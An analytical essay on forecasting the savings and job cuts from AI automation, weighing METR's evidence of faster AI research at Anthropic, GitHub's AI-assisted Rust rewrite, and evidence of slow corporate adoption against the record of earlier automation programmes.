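Most earlier tools changed little in the years after installation. An RPA robot, for example, improved only when a developer wrote a new rule. By contrast, a company that rents an AI model may get several better versions before it finishes the roll-out.

Suppose an AI agent handles customer requests and passes the ones it can't resolve to clerks. The business case forecasts that the agent will do 75% of the work. It passes on 40% of the work in the first year, 20% in the second and 10% in the third.

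| Year | Work taken over | Ratio to a forecast of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.07 |
| 3 | 90% | 1.2 |

An auditor would record a shortfall after one year but find after three that the company had beaten its forecast. This happens only if the forecast didn't already assume better models. If managers had expected 90% by the second year, the ratio in that year would be 0.89. Executives seem to raise their expectations as AI improves, so faster progress doesn't guarantee more accurate forecasts.

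The most detailed evidence on how fast AI models are improving comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

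The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The speed-up also concerns tasks with clear answers, which many office tasks lack. But METR's separate tests of public models also suggest a speed-up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

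The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios about advanced AI, updated its forecasts five days after METR's assessment. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that in 2027 AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers, unless companies deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. METR's assessment was the update's biggest single source, so the two aren't independent evidence.

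The group's earlier forecasts show that predictions can overestimate or underestimate AI's abilities. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later revised that figure to about 75%. This resembles the shortfalls in savings forecasts. Then in November they estimated that AI was speeding up research more than their scenario had predicted for that date. In August, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. They had already been moving their forecast dates earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one author's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

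### What GitHub's rewrite cost

Finished work also provides evidence. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, used AI agents to rewrite the program that runs its Copilot coding assistant. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reported that this produced more than 800,000 lines of code in about 14.5 weeks. GitHub kept releasing new versions during the rewrite. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, noted that headlines credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 of tokens, the units of text that AI suppliers charge for.

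GitHub's own account, which Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes, estimates that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. If that team had five people costing $250,000 each per year, the bill would have been $1.25 million to $2.5 million. One engineer for 14.5 weeks costs about $70,000, so with the tokens the new total is about $190,000, or 85% to 92% less. (This leaves out the time that colleagues spent helping and reviewing.)

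A business case that promised to save GitHub $1 million or more would still have been wrong. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. Without them, GitHub would presumably have kept the old code and spent nothing on replacing it, so the rewrite increased the company's spending, even though it was valuable and its price was low.

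Software rewrites are also unusually well suited to agents, because the old program shows exactly what the new one must do. An Anthropic engineer who used agents to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, had a test suite with a million automated checks (Willison, 2026). The tokens cost an estimated $165,000. Anthropic estimates that a million-line rewrite used to cost $3 million to $4 million over four years, though like GitHub it sells the tools that do the work.

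Most companies have nothing like those million checks for deciding whether an agent has handled a complaint or an insurance claim correctly. The software researcher Arie van Deursen worries that boards will generalise too readily. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, he calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise millions of lines in months, and says he knows many board members who would love to believe it. GitHub's rewrite has since weakened his objection for well-tested software, but not for a bank's 30-year-old system whose rules nobody remembers.

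### The case that companies still set the pace

Those who disagree accept that the models are improving but argue that model capability was never the main constraint. Before an AI agent can pay claims, someone has to give it access to the data, approve its use, and decide who is liable for its mistakes. Managers then have to reorganise the staff.

Suppose an automation programme takes 24 months, of which building the software takes 4 and everything else takes 20. If AI makes the building ten times faster, the programme takes 20.4 months, or 15% less. But AI might also speed up some of the other work, for example by cleaning data or drafting the risk assessment. If it halved those 20 months as well, the programme would take 10.4 months. So the time saved depends on how much of the 20 months is work and how much is waiting for someone to make a decision.

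Something similar applies even to AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers at Anthropic may be working about ten times faster, yet overall progress has only doubled. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Anthropic's supply of it hasn't grown tenfold. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing for experiments are equally important, so quadrupling labour alone only doubles the rate of software improvement. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.)

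Survey evidence is consistent with slow adoption. S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026) concludes that problems with trust, data and skills limit how much labour AI can replace. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of McKinsey's 2026 respondents were scaling up agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that in February 2026, 41% of US employees said their organisation had integrated AI, up three percentage points in a quarter. At that pace, the share would take more than three years to reach 80%.

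In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He compares AI with electricity and other technologies that spread slowly through the economy, but makes an exception for a future break such as AI improving itself. Four months later, METR published evidence that AI was speeding up its own development at Anthropic.

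Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has seen that evidence and still expects a longer wait. In an interview for Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that within three years AI will set off a runaway cycle of software improvement without much more computing power. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil also expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large video game store, by the end of 2027, so the later date doesn't reflect a low opinion of AI.

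The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 but thinks automating a job is harder than it looks. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls it naive to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities that people use in their jobs.

### Three forecasts that need different evidence

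Much of this dispute comes from treating three forecasts as one.

| Forecast | Example | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 | tests of models and records of finished work |
| What firms will save | a firm cuts costs of $500m by 20% in two years | results of earlier savings programmes |
| How many jobs will go | 17% to 21% of firms report cuts by mid-2027 | payrolls, hiring data and repeated surveys |

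The record of ERP, offshoring and RPA is mainly evidence about whether organisations achieve the savings they forecast. It can't put an upper limit on what AI will be able to do. Canada's payroll system cost its government billions, but that is no evidence about whether a model in 2027 will be able to calculate retroactive pay. The fact that most automation programmes disappoint is not a good reason to dismiss METR's findings, because those programmes are the wrong reference class.

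Firms don't necessarily save money as soon as AI can do their work. Even if AI could do all of a firm's office work tomorrow, the firm would still have to end contracts, pay severance and get its regulators' approval before it saved anything. The record of savings forecasts is only partly useful for judging forecasts of job cuts, because job cuts and savings don't always occur together.

AI may become so capable that the second forecast no longer belongs in the old reference class. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view can fail for outcomes beyond all precedent. A forecaster can allow for this by weighting two possibilities by their probability. Suppose programmes achieve 0.7 times their forecast savings if AI performs like earlier tools, and 1.5 times (an invented figure) if it breaks the pattern. If *p* is the chance of a break, the expected ratio of achieved to forecast savings is 0.7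 + 0.8*p*.

| Chance that AI becomes that capable in time | Expected ratio if firms benefit at once | If they benefit in time in only a third of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (the middle of Erdil's range) | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 50% (the middle of the AI Futures Project's range) | 1.10 | 0.83 |

These probabilities refer to slightly different events and dates, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that how quickly firms can use a better model matters about as much as whether one arrives, at least for a two-year savings forecast. Someone who agrees with the AI Futures Project about the technology but thinks companies adapt slowly would expect the $100 million programme to save about $83 million, almost the same as someone who agrees with Erdil and thinks companies adapt immediately.

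### New firms built around AI

Almost every case in the record is an existing organisation changing an old process. A new firm has no old payroll system to replace and no clerks to move to other departments. It can design its work around AI from the start and hire people only for the remaining work.

Such a firm has no realisation ratio because it never promised to cut anything. The job losses it causes occur at its competitors. Suppose an established insurer employs 1,000 claims clerks, and a new insurer needs only 5% as many for the same work. If the new insurer takes a fifth of the older firm's customers, the older firm needs about 200 fewer clerks, while the new one hires about 10. About 190 jobs have gone, though the older insurer may never have automated anything, or may have run an AI programme that a survey recorded as a failure.

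This is probably the most plausible way for AI to restructure an industry faster than the record suggests. But a new insurer, for example, needs a licence, capital and customers' trust, and is as liable for wrong decisions as an established one. The change should happen first in businesses such as software and marketing, where customers can switch easily and regulation is light.

### What should change a forecaster's mind

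Several observations over the next year or two would help settle whether the old ratios still apply. The thresholds in the table are judgements, but it is better to write them down before the results are known.

| Observation | AI is breaking the pattern | The old ratios still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Firms reporting AI job cuts in McKinsey's mid-2027 survey | 30% or more | 20% or less |
| Savings compared with the original business case, including abandoned programmes | average ratio near 1 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
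| Companies running fully autonomous agents (7% in Bain's 2026 survey) | a third or more | still below 15% |
| Time from approval to first savings in a large programme | under a year | two years or more |
| Market share of new firms with very few staff | rising quickly in several industries | confined to software |

The second row deserves the most weight, but few companies will publish the figures for it. The figures for the first row will be public by about autumn 2027, although a single high result could come from cuts that were just late.

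More evidence like METR's should make a forecaster expect more capable AI, especially if it comes from several companies and covers messy tasks without clear answers. It should raise the savings forecast by much less until firms report lower costs for the same amount of work. Announcements of large job cuts should barely change the savings forecast.

For now, the new evidence about AI is a better reason to widen the range of expected savings than to change the central estimate. For the firm that promised $100 million, $72 million is still a fair central estimate, but the chance of saving well over $100 million is higher than it would have been for an ERP system.
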